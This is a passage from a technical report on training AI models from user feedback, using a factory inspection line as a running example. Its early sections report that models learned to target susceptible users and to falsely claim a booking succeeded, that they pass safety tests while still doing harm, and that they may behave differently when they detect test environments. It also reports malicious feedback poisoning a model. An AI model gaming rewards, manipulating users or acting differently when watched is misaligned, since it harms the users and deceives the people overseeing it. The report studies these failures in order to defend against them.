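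The word "gullible" may have made the task too easy, so the researchers ran a follow-up experiment with other clues. Half of the users were susceptible. In one version, susceptible users differed from the others only in their favorite color, and the model learned to target them faster than it had with the original descriptions. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to identify susceptible users from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

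The color result matters for cameras because a photograph can show who is likely to judge it. If a lenient inspector's station has a warmer lamp, the model could learn to raise doubtful flags more often under warm light. The plant should keep inspectors' names out of the model's input, vary who marks each station's photographs, and compare results by station.

#### Safeguards that moved the problem

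Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training on user feedback, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model.

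Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that training models to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

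These experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users, but they don't measure how common such users are. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behavior, and an AI model made most of the judgements about harm. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others that found related effects with real people, who judged answers to lower-stakes factual and coding questions.

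### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues agree that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that the hacking is less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and will notice when the model doesn't help. Developers can then treat each attempted exploit as a bug report and use it to improve the reward.

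In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gives another argument for real use. He says a model can sometimes detect when it is in a fake environment, and may try tricks there that it wouldn't use in production.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes the stronger claim that rewards based directly on user feedback can avoid reward hacking. OneRec-V2 is not a chatbot but a system that recommends short videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou. Its reward compares how long a user watched a video with how long the same user watched others of similar length, because raw viewing time would favor long videos. The top quarter of videos in each training batch get +1, videos the user explicitly disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

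The OneRec team compared this reward with a learned reward model that combined several goals, and with a mixture of the two. The table shows changes from the previous system, OneRec-V1, on the main Kuaishou app.

| | Reward model | Direct user signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

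Direct signals produced the largest gain in time spent, which is closely related to what they rewarded, and the smallest gains in likes and comments. This shows that the reward worked as designed, but not that users were better off. In a separate test where the new system handled all requests, views of videos without an established audience fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on a lighter version. That test compared whole systems, so the reward may not have caused the drop. The team acknowledges that its reward relies on a rule linking short-term viewing to long-term value and doesn't optimize long-term value directly.

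The main evidence on the other side comes from Meta's chatbots, where Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted reactions as direct rewards. Several differences help explain why these companies reached opposite conclusions:

| | What users' reactions measure | Can users check the result? | What the model can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Whether the code was useful enough to keep | Often, by running it | Code, tool calls and messages |
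| OneRec-V2 | How long someone watched | They know whether they enjoyed the video, but not its long-term effect | Which videos to recommend |
| Meta's chatbots | Whether someone liked a reply or kept talking | Often not, if the reply contains facts or advice | Anything in the reply, including its tone |

Meta also used reward models to predict users' reactions, which added prediction errors that training could exploit. Using the reactions directly removes those errors, but Composer's broken tool calls show that other exploitable errors remain. Jackson and colleagues' argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, which is hard to achieve.

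Real users offer the most protection when they can see the consequences of an answer before they judge it. An inspector who examines a flagged part can do this, as the programmer can. A technician who asks what a warning light means is more like someone chatting with Meta's assistant, and may reward a confident mistake. The same plant could therefore train the model directly on inspectors' ratings of its flags, but use technicians' ratings only to choose which answers an expert should review.

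### Warning signs and remedies

The most useful warning sign is a reward that rises while an independent measure of correctness stays flat or falls. On the inspection line, that measure could come from parts with known answers and a random audit, both kept out of training. For the visual assistant, an expert could check a sample of diagnoses against the machines themselves. The check should compare results across groups of users as well as on average. If a model mistreats 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users.

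The plant should also use this measure to decide when to stop training. Williams and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward, as they expected a developer would, and that checkpoint was often harmful.

#### Limiting how far training goes

A stronger drift penalty makes it harder for a rare exploit to become common, as in the example of the reassuring answer about the warning light. Developers can also limit the weight on user feedback, as Han and colleagues did, or reject a checkpoint whose reward rises suspiciously far, as Nie and colleagues now do. These limits also slow real improvement. They can't fix a reward that is higher for the wrong answer, so the plant still has to look for the cause.

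#### Waiting for the outcome

The plant can delay part of the reward until the result is clear. A technician's thumbs up might add a provisional +0.2, with the rest depending on whether the same fault returns within a week. The assistant would then get little reward for describing a leak as condensation. The delayed reward would be noisy because machines also fail for unrelated reasons, and it would apply to answers from an older checkpoint.

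The delay also has to be long enough. In Williams and colleagues' test of risky advice, the simulated users who followed the advice had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Delaying the reward only until that first experience would still have favored the bad advice.

#### Investigating sudden changes

Jackson and colleagues discovered Composer's unnecessary questions by tracking how often it edited code, which shows the value of monitoring behavior as well as reward. A plant can track the share of answers that request another photograph, contain invalid coordinates or agree with the technician's guess. If the assistant answers 200 questions a day and normally requests another photograph for 5% of them, 20 or more requests would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 250. Such a day is worth investigating, although the cause may be a dirty lens rather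 than the model exploiting the feedback.

Nie and colleagues look for problems earlier, by comparing how often features such as emojis appear in preferred and rejected replies. They also track these features after each stage of training. But the reward doesn't cause every change. When they removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the average number in the chatbot's replies still rose from 0.20 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages. So if an inspection model starts writing longer descriptions, an engineer should check the training examples as well as the reward.

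### Malicious feedback

Some people may try to mislead the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information to everyone who uses a model. The risk is greatest for products that anyone can use, but at a plant, malicious feedback could also come from a compromised account or an employee with a grievance.

The plant can reduce this risk by accepting feedback only from identified accounts and limiting each person's influence on an update. It should check factual corrections against a trusted source, such as the machine's manual, before training on them. If it records where every reward came from, engineers can remove suspicious feedback and retrain from a checkpoint that predates it.

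## Learning new things without losing old skills

The inspection model uses the same weights for every part, so training it on a new part can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills it learned earlier. This can happen even when the update does what engineers wanted, because the new data doesn't penalize mistakes on older parts. The model can then get worse at inspecting those parts while its reward rises.

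### Measuring forgetting

The plant needs a test set for each kind of part and has to run all of them after every update. Suppose it trains the model on brackets, then housings, then gears. Half of the parts in each test set are defective, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Brackets | Housings | Gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| After training on brackets | 92% | 58% | 51% |
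| After training on housings | 85% | 90% | 54% |
| After training on gears | 78% | 84% | 91% |

Forgetting is the model's best accuracy so far on a part minus its current accuracy on that part. It is 14 points for brackets, 6 for housings and 0 for gears, which the model has only just learned. The average across the three parts is 6.7 points. Some researchers leave out the newest task, which would raise the average here to 10, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. A low figure can also mean that the model never learned much.

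Overall accuracy in production can hide the loss. If gears now make up 90% of the parts, and brackets and housings 5% each, the last update raises the weighted average from 57% to 90%, even though it makes the model worse at both older parts.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO and two other reinforcement learning methods. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, without returning to earlier sets. Software gave the rewards, mainly for matching the correct answer.

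| | Before training | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, the first task | 90.5% | 76.1% | 93.0% |
| Average of the seven tasks | 49.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Average forgetting, in points | – | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| MMMU, a general test with images | 52.1% | 40.1% | 54.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, a general text test | 47.5% | 30.6% | 48.3% |

A model given supervised training on all seven tasks at once, rather than in sequence, averaged 62.9% on them, but its MMLU-Pro score still fell to 33.2%. A plant that tested the model only on its own parts would miss this kind of loss.

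The comparison probably overstates how well GRPO preserves old skills relative to supervised training. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, so each step could change the weights more. GRPO also learned much less about pathology images, reaching 41.3% compared with 62.2% for supervised training, and a model that learns less is likely to forget less.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. The tasks were mathematics, science questions and tool use for a text-only model, and picking up a can in simulation for a vision-language-action model. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply after training on mathematics.

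#### Why the training method matters

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far the new model's answers drift from the old model's. They measure drift with the KL divergence, averaged over inputs from the new task:

$$D = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the inspection model can describe a scratched part in three ways, two of which are correct. Both new models below give a correct description 98% of the time.

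| Description | Old model | New model that stays close | New model that imitates one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scratch beside the bolt hole" (right) | 60% | 73.5% | 1% |
| "Surface mark near the bolt hole" (right) | 20% | 24.5% | 97% |
| "Crack in the bolt hole" (wrong) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Drift $D$ | 0 | 0.30 | 2.60 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce the result in the middle column, because it starts from the model's own answers and rewards both correct descriptions equally. Supervised training produces the result in the last column if the person who wrote the examples happened to prefer "surface mark".

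To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, where any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image. Drift predicted 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes, while the size of the weight changes predicted at most 58%. In the language-model experiments, drift predicted 71%. When the researchers gave supervised training the set of right labels closest to the network's existing answers, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training therefore isn't harmful in itself, and how much forgetting it causes depends heavily on the choice of examples.

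Filtered fine-tuning on the model's fresh answers, instead of an old log, preserved earlier skills about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from wrong answers but took all its examples from sources other than the model preserved those skills about as poorly as supervised training. These results support using filtered fine-tuning for the inspection model's descriptions, as long as the log is recent.

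The argument doesn't apply to the flags, which have only one right answer. Any method that makes the model always give that answer causes the same drift on those photographs. Supervised training on relabeled flags can still damage other skills, so the plant needs another way to protect those skills.

Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation. GRPO doesn't update the weights on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, whereas supervised training keeps updating them toward the given answer. They didn't measure whether those extra updates interfere with old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation has better support, because they changed the drift directly and forgetting changed with it.

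#### Robots that learn one task after another

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on a series of simulated tasks, using GRPO and LoRA adapters but no method designed to prevent forgetting. In one group of tasks, average success rose from 56.9% to 81.2%, with only 0.3 points of forgetting. Forgetting also stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks. Success on tasks outside the training sequence rose from 51.5% to 57.1%.

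Reinforcement learning, LoRA and a large model each helped limit forgetting. Forgetting rose to 78.7 points with supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, to 40.9 when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and to 11.4 with a network of only 12 million weights. Hu and colleagues suggest that a large model has so many weights that an update for one task rarely disturbs the directions that matter for another. They estimated this interference at 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

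The run without LoRA ended at 7.3% success, far below where it started. This looks more like a failure of training than ordinary forgetting. Lai and colleagues updated all the weights with GRPO and did not see a similar collapse.

Forgetting was worse on a real robot arm than in simulation. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) taught an arm four tasks in turn, replaying five demonstrations of each earlier task. Forgetting was 6.1 points with GRPO and 18.3 with supervised training. The reward measured how closely the model's movements matched a demonstration, so nobody had to judge the robot's attempts.

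### When new categories compete with old ones

Models trained with reinforcement learning forget much more when they add new categories to ones they already know. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model 200 kinds of object, 20 at a time, with five labeled images of each. Forgetting averaged 39.8 points with supervised training and 20.0 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

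The difference from Lai and colleagues' 2.3 points probably comes mostly from the task, although the model here was also smaller and had fewer examples. Lai and colleagues trained their model on different kinds of question in turn. Here the question stayed the same and the prompt listed every category so far, but only the newest categories were ever correct answers during training. The model could therefore earn rewards while ignoring the old names. An inspection model that learns "dent" after "scratch" and "crack" could likewise earn rewards by calling everything a dent.

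Models forgot far less when they learned the same categories in a new visual style than when they learned new categories. On a set of six styles, forgetting was 1.3 points with supervised training and 0.3 with GRPO. A new lamp on the production line may therefore cause less forgetting than a new type of defect.

#### How RaPO works

Lou and colleagues noticed that answers with the same reward could differ greatly in drift. In a test late in the sequence, rewarding only the correct answers with low drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with high drift increased it. Their method, Retention-aware Policy Optimization (RaPO), turns this into a reward:

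1. Keep a frozen copy of the model from the end of the previous task.
2. For each new answer, average over its tokens the log-probability under the current model minus the log-probability under the frozen copy. Replace a negative average with zero. The result is the answer's drift, $d$.
3. Add a retention reward to the task reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,e^{-20d}$$

4. Subtract the group's average reward, as in GRPO, but divide by a slowly changing average of the spread in rewards. This average carries over from one task to the next, so the updates don't suddenly change size when a new task begins.

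Suppose two correct descriptions each earn a task reward of 1, and their drifts are 0.02 and 0.10. With the retention reward added, their totals are 1.34 and 1.07, so training favors the first, whereas ordinary GRPO would treat them equally. The retention reward can't exceed 0.5, so a wrong answer with no drift still scores below a right one with a lot of drift. A plant whose reward model gives finer scores, such as 0.8 and 0.6, would need a lower cap to keep the better answer ahead.

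| | Final accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 64.5% | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 74.7% | 20.0 |
| GRPO with the steadier spread | 79.4% | 13.2 |
| GRPO with the retention reward | 82.6% | 8.4 |
| RaPO (both) | 85.9% | 4.7 |
| GRPO on all categories at once | 91.5% | – |

RaPO was less successful with categories that look alike. On 200 species of birds, it reduced forgetting from 45.5 points to 19.1. That remaining loss would still be serious for a factory that has to distinguish many similar defects.

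### From automatic checks to human marks

These experiments on forgetting all used automatic rewards, so their results may not carry over to operators' marks. In RESPECT, Chen and colleagues trained a model on real players' replies but didn't measure what it lost outside the game.

Noisy rewards could weaken the protection. Suppose GRPO generates eight descriptions of a part and all eight are right. With perfect rewards, the group produces no update. If each reward has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is wrong and the group produces an update. If only one right answer is marked wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65. Such errors may average out over many groups, but until they do, they change the weights when no change was needed.

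Another difference is that the inspection line trains on answers an older checkpoint gave during deployment. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study methods that do this. Frequent updates keep the logged answers close to those the current model would give, but each update is another chance for the model to forget old skills.

Two methods learn from preferences instead of correct answers. *CPPO* (2024), an early text-only method, adapts PPO to preferences that change between topics or over time. It weights each example by whether it should teach the model something new or reinforce what the model already does. *φ-DPO* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to multimodal models. In each pair, the preferred answer suits the new task and preserves earlier skills, while the rejected one shows forgetting. The previous checkpoint serves as the reference model, which limits drift. The researchers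 built these pairs for existing benchmarks, so the pairs differ from the marks that busy operators make on live answers.

A plant could test how noise in the rewards affects its own model by training two copies on the same data for a new part, with 10% of the rewards reversed for one copy, and then comparing their accuracy on older parts. Repeating the test with the mistakes its inspectors actually make would be more informative, since those are rarely random.

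### Four ways to protect old skills

#### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. Lai and colleagues tried it with a smaller vision-language model and three tasks. In supervised training, a 25% share of old data reduced forgetting from 4.4 points to 2.8, but also lowered average accuracy from 70.5% to 69.9%. With GRPO and no replay, forgetting was 0.4 points.

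On the inspection line, a 25% share would mean adding 167 old photographs to the day's 500 new ones, which takes a third more computing. The plant should draw them equally from each old part type, because a random draw from the archive would mostly return the most common parts. The plant can discard some old photographs, but it needs to keep the labels current on those it replays. If a customer tightens the scratch limit from 3 mm to 2 mm, replaying a photograph of a 2.5 mm scratch still labeled "no defect" would teach the model to accept scratches the customer now rejects.

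#### Penalizing drift

A drift penalty subtracts $\beta D$ from the average reward, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength and $D$ is a measure of drift like the one above. The program has to run the old model as well as the new one, which takes more memory and computation.

The usual penalty does little to prevent forgetting. In Lou and colleagues' experiment, adding it to GRPO reduced forgetting from 22.9 points to 20.0. Lai and colleagues got almost the same average accuracy without it, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. One reason the penalty has so little effect on forgetting may be that it applies equally to right and wrong answers, while RaPO's reward helps choose among the right ones.

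The penalty also uses only photographs of the new part. A plant that has kept old photographs could calculate it on those too, which would protect the old answers more directly. Unlike replay with labels, this would work on photographs that nobody has marked. But it would also preserve the old model's mistakes, so the plant should leave out photographs where the model shows a habit the plant wants to correct.

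The choice of old model also affects forgetting. RaPO lost 4.7 points to forgetting when it measured drift from the previous task's model and 9.4 when it measured it from the original model, which had not been trained on the intermediate tasks.

#### Adding small sets of weights

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. Training needs less memory, and the plant can save a separate adapter for every update.

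LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting by itself: supervised training with LoRA still led to 78.7 points of forgetting. But Hu and colleagues found that when LoRA was combined with reinforcement learning, other methods added little improvement. The table gives their results for one group of simulated tasks, with every method using GRPO and LoRA.

| Method | Success on trained tasks | Forgetting, in points | Success on other tasks |
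|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2% | 0.6 | 49.2% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 66.1% | 0.7 | 52.6% |
| Merging old and new weights | 66.0% | 2.9 | 53.7% |
| Separate weights for each task | 79.6% | 0 | 51.5% |
| Training on all tasks at once | 85.8% | – | 51.2% |

Giving each task its own adapter prevents forgetting, because training on one task never changes another task's adapter. This would suit a factory that always knows which part is on the line and can load the matching adapter. However, corrections on brackets can't help with housings, and somebody has to maintain and test an adapter for every part.

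#### Updating only some layers

A plant can also train some of the model's existing weights and freeze the rest. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught vision-language models five skills in sequence, including counting, identifying birds and reading clocks. They used supervised training and measured forgetting on eight general tests.

| Weights updated | Gain on new skills, in points | Change on general tests, in points |
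|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention layers only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward layers, with their output weights frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Vision encoder only | +9.6 | −10.8 |

Attention layers combine information from different words and image patches, while feed-forward layers have more influence on which word comes next. After training a model's feed-forward layers on counting, Zhu and colleagues found that the model had become more likely to produce numbers in ordinary image captions. Freezing the output weights of those layers limited this shift. Some lost accuracy came back when the model learned the next skill, so a low score after an update doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone.

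This approach adds little overhead because it needs no old data or second model. But the best layers to train may differ for reinforcement learning, and a plant with an unusual camera may need to train the vision encoder even though training it worked poorly here.

### Keeping the weights fixed

A plant can avoid changing the model's weights by storing corrections in a memory that the system checks when it inspects a new part. PatchCore, the image-only inspection system that Abbas and colleagues tested with simulated operator corrections, keeps such a memory of patches from photographs of defect-free parts. Each correction takes effect immediately, without retraining.

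Keeping the weights fixed didn't fully protect old skills. Abbas and colleagues measured the chance that the system would rate a random defective part as more suspicious than a random sound one. When the system started with a full training set, corrections raised this chance from 83% to 97% for toothbrushes but lowered it from 87% to 82% for metal grids. Performance got significantly worse on four of the 15 product types, probably because the system was storing image patches it didn't need.

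The researchers then added a filter that stores a patch only if it is different enough from those already in memory. They set the threshold at the median distance between normal patches and the existing memory. With the filter, only the results for grids still got significantly worse.

The main advantage of a memory is that corrections are easier to reverse. If the plant labels each stored patch with the operator and the time, it can delete one person's mistaken corrections without losing anyone else's. A weight update blends hundreds of marks, so removing one means restoring an old checkpoint and training again. The plant would still need backups, because the PatchCore software discards random patches when its memory is full.

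The disadvantage of storing corrections is that each one helps mainly with similar cases. The simplest memory for a language model is a set of earlier examples in the prompt, but adding these didn't help in Fallah and colleagues' text-only experiment.

Robots can learn to make better use of a memory. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a module that uses the robot's past observations, actions and rewards to adjust its next movements. Before deployment, they trained the module on records of robots improving with practice. An operator can create such records by controlling none of each attempt at first, then a third, then two thirds and finally all of it. After deployment, only the memory changes.

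| Average success in simulation | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| GRPO, which updates the weights | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| VLRLA | 66.2% | 60.6% |

VLRLA matched GRPO on new tasks without changing any weights during deployment, but its gain over the original model fell from 17.6 points on familiar tasks to 7.3 on new ones. Clearing VLRLA's memory restores the robot's original behavior. Deleting a single bad experience would be harder than in PatchCore, because VLRLA's memory holds the network's internal representations, which an engineer can't read.

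When a new part arrives, the plant could run a PatchCore system beside the inspection line's vision-language model. Operators' corrections would reduce PatchCore's false alarms from the first day, and the plant could save those corrections for the vision-language model's next weight update.

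## Testing and releasing each update

After each update, the new checkpoint may inspect parts better, forget how to inspect older parts, or only get better at earning reward. Engineers have to find out which of these happened before the new checkpoint replaces the current one. They can start with the tests that take the least time and computing, so that a bad candidate fails before it affects anyone's work.

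### Why the training reward can't be the release test

Training raises the measured reward, including any part that comes from mistakes in the feedback. The quieter checkpoint described earlier raised the line's daily reward from −180 to +80 while nearly tripling the missed defects. Users' ratings in a live test have the same weakness if similar ratings trained the model, as they did for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

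When engineers pick the checkpoint with the highest reward, its score will tend to be too high, even if the reward is unbiased. Suppose training produces 20 equally good checkpoints, and each one's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Engineers therefore need to test the chosen checkpoint again on cases they did not use to train or choose it.

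### From frozen data to full release

#### Freeze the data and the reward code

Engineers save the exact list of marks, the program that turned them into rewards, and the candidate's weights. Before seeing any results, they also write down the limits the candidate has to meet. Then they recompute the rewards. If the rewards for a day's 160 right and 340 wrong flags totaled −180 during training but now total −95, somebody has changed the value of a wrong flag from −1 to −0.75, and the engineers no longer know which reward produced the candidate.

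Another mistake at this stage is to put photographs of the same part in both the training data and the test set. Two photographs of one scratched bracket test the model on nearly the same thing, so the plant should split its data by part instead of by photograph.

#### Test old skills and rare dangerous cases

The candidate fails if its accuracy on any older part type falls by more than the limit. With 20 part types and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, there is a 64% chance that accuracy will seem to have fallen on at least one part type where it has not changed. Engineers should therefore repeat a failed test on new photographs before rejecting the candidate.

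Rare dangerous defects, such as cracks in a load-bearing part, need their own test set because they barely affect the average score. If the set has 300 photographs of cracks, a model that misses 1% of such cracks has only a 5% chance of detecting them all. With 60 photographs, a model that misses 5% has the same chance.

#### Compare with audited truth

Next, engineers run the candidate on photographs from past audits, in which inspectors checked the true condition of what was photographed. The candidate fails if its reward has risen but its accuracy on these photographs hasn't. The plant has to keep some audits out of training for this test. Twenty days of random audits contain only about 17 missed defects, so the test catches few failures except large ones.

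#### Run it unseen beside the current model

In a shadow run, the candidate answers every live photograph, but operators act only on the current model's answers. The inspector also marks the parts that only the candidate flagged, mixed in with the rest. A day might look like this:

| Flagged by | Parts | Real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 440 | 150 |
| Current model only | 60 | 10 |
| Candidate only | 40 | 14 |

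The current model is right on 160 of 500 flags (32%) and the candidate on 164 of 480 (34.2%). The extra 40 marks take less than three minutes. They also show that the candidate misses four fewer defects a day, since it catches 14 that the current model misses and misses 10 that the current model catches. Defects that both models miss don't affect the difference.

Typical failures in a shadow run are slow answers, invalid coordinates, and a sudden surge of flags on one part type. A shadow run can't show how people will react to the candidate model. It also works badly for a robot, because each movement changes the next camera image. Visual assistants have a similar problem, because a technician's second question depends on the first answer.

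#### Release it to a small share

The software now sends a random 10% of the photographs to the candidate. For the assistant, it would choose a random 10% of the technicians, so that nobody switches versions during a repair. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes such random routing as typical among AI providers.

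On the line, a 10% share gives 50 flags a day. The plant could stop the test if 20 or fewer of the first 100 flags are right. This rule would stop about 89% of candidates whose precision (the share of their flags that are right) had halved to 16%, and less than 1% of those whose precision was unchanged. Engineers should also watch for operators taking longer over each part or overriding the model more often.

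#### Widen or roll back

If nothing goes wrong, the share can rise to half and then to all the photographs. Other software that uses the model's output may still fail. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and others use the estimate to suggest anesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. An update that makes the first system more accurate can make the others worse, because engineers validated them on its old scores. On the inspection line, a sorting program might scrap any part with a defect probability above 0.9. If a candidate gave higher probabilities, the program would scrap more sound parts, even if the candidate's flags were better.

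To roll back quickly, the plant needs the old checkpoint loaded with its original prompt and settings. A rollback doesn't remove the faulty training data or reward, so the next candidate may fail in the same way unless engineers find the cause before they train again.

### An unchanged checkpoint as a control

Precision can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the released model's precision rises from 32% in January to 38% in June. If January's checkpoint, still running, scores 36% in June, only 2 of the 6 points come from training. The other 4 might come from a better lamp, a batch with more defects or a more lenient inspector. Chen and colleagues brought back their first model in the tangram game to make the same check.

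On the line, the control can run in shadow, which takes some computing and a few extra marks. The assistant's control has to answer a small share of real questions, provided it's still safe enough to use. A change in the control's results could come from the parts or the inspectors, so the plant should also have inspectors re-mark some stored photographs from January.

Comparing each candidate with the same old checkpoint, used as a control, also reveals slow decline. If the test allows each release to be half a point worse than the last, ten releases can lose five points without any of them failing. The comparison should cover only part types the control was trained on.

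### How many judged flags a comparison needs

To compare two versions on separate photographs, the plant needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

judged flags for each version, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their true precisions. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of that size.

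For a rise from 32% to 34%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.442/0.0004, or about 8,700 flags per version. If the two versions share the line's 500 daily flags equally, that takes 35 days. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the time:

| Precision rises from 32% to | Flags per version | Days at 250 each per day |
|---|---|---|
| 32.2% | 855,000 | 3,400 (over nine years) |
| 34% | 8,700 | 35 |
| 37% | 1,400 | 6 |
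| 42% | 360 | 1.5 |

If the candidate received only 10% of the photographs, detecting the two-point rise would take more than three months. Checking the result every day and stopping as soon as it looked significant would raise the chance of a false positive over 35 days from 5% to more than 25%.

The shadow run is much faster because both models process the same photographs and only their disagreements affect the comparison. With the numbers in the shadow-run table, it would detect the rise in precision in under two days and the four extra defects caught per day in about 12 days. These times depend on the two models agreeing on most flags. Where a shadow run isn't possible, as with the assistant, the plant has to use the slower comparison or look only for larger effects.

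#### Hourly, daily or monthly updates

Composer's developers can release several checkpoints a day because their product has enormous traffic. If an inspection line released one a day, its operators would not know whether most of them helped. If each update raised precision by 0.2 points, a live comparison would take nine years to confirm the gain from one update. If no update had any effect, a year of daily tests at the 5% level would still show about nine false improvements and nine false declines.

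Combining ten of these updates into one release gives a gain of two points, which the plant can measure in 35 days. With fewer releases, the plant can also test each one on more audited parts, and inspectors have time to learn the new version's weaknesses.

Frequent updates, though, keep the training data closer to on-policy and fix a new part's false alarms sooner. When something breaks, a small update is also easier to diagnose than one that combines several changes, as the GPT-4o update did. A reasonable compromise for the line is to train every night but release about once a month, after a shadow run of roughly two weeks. If the current model starts failing between releases, restoring an older checkpoint is usually safer than rushing out a new one.

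### Approving changes in advance

Regulators usually assess a product once, before its sale, which doesn't suit a model that keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker then doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan describes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. The current guidance dates from August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

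An inspection line for brackets isn't a medical device, but its plan could follow the same outline:

| Part of the plan | On the inspection line |
|---|---|
| Intended changes | Monthly retraining on inspectors' marks, for existing part types, with the same cameras and reward |
| Methods | The release steps above, with a limit for each |
| Likely impact | Fewer false alarms, with a risk of missed cracks and of forgetting older parts |

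A new part type or a new value for wrong flags would fall outside this plan. Human feedback makes such plans harder to write because nobody knows in advance what the operators will teach the model. The plan can specify the method and set limits on the results, but it can't describe the new behavior.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its own exemption for planned changes. Its main requirements, which cover "high-risk" systems, don't yet apply as of December 2026. An amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, in effect since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

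Most inspection lines probably won't count as high-risk. Under the amendment, a system used only for quality control unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A system that checks the paint on door handles should therefore be excluded, but one that checks brake parts for cracks might not be. For robots and other machinery, the amendment moves the main requirements into separate machinery rules, which are due to apply by August 2, 2028.

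#### When retraining requires a new assessment

In the EU, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that changes a system learns after release are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. CERRE lists training on new human feedback among the changes that may alter a system's risks, and adds that learned changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

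A plant that buys a high-risk model and substantially modifies it can become the legal provider, with all of a provider's duties. The amendment requires the original provider to share documentation and known failure modes and to give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Live tests can also bring legal duties. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but CERRE points out that this exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, which has a separate procedure for high-risk systems.

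#### Feedback loops and human oversight

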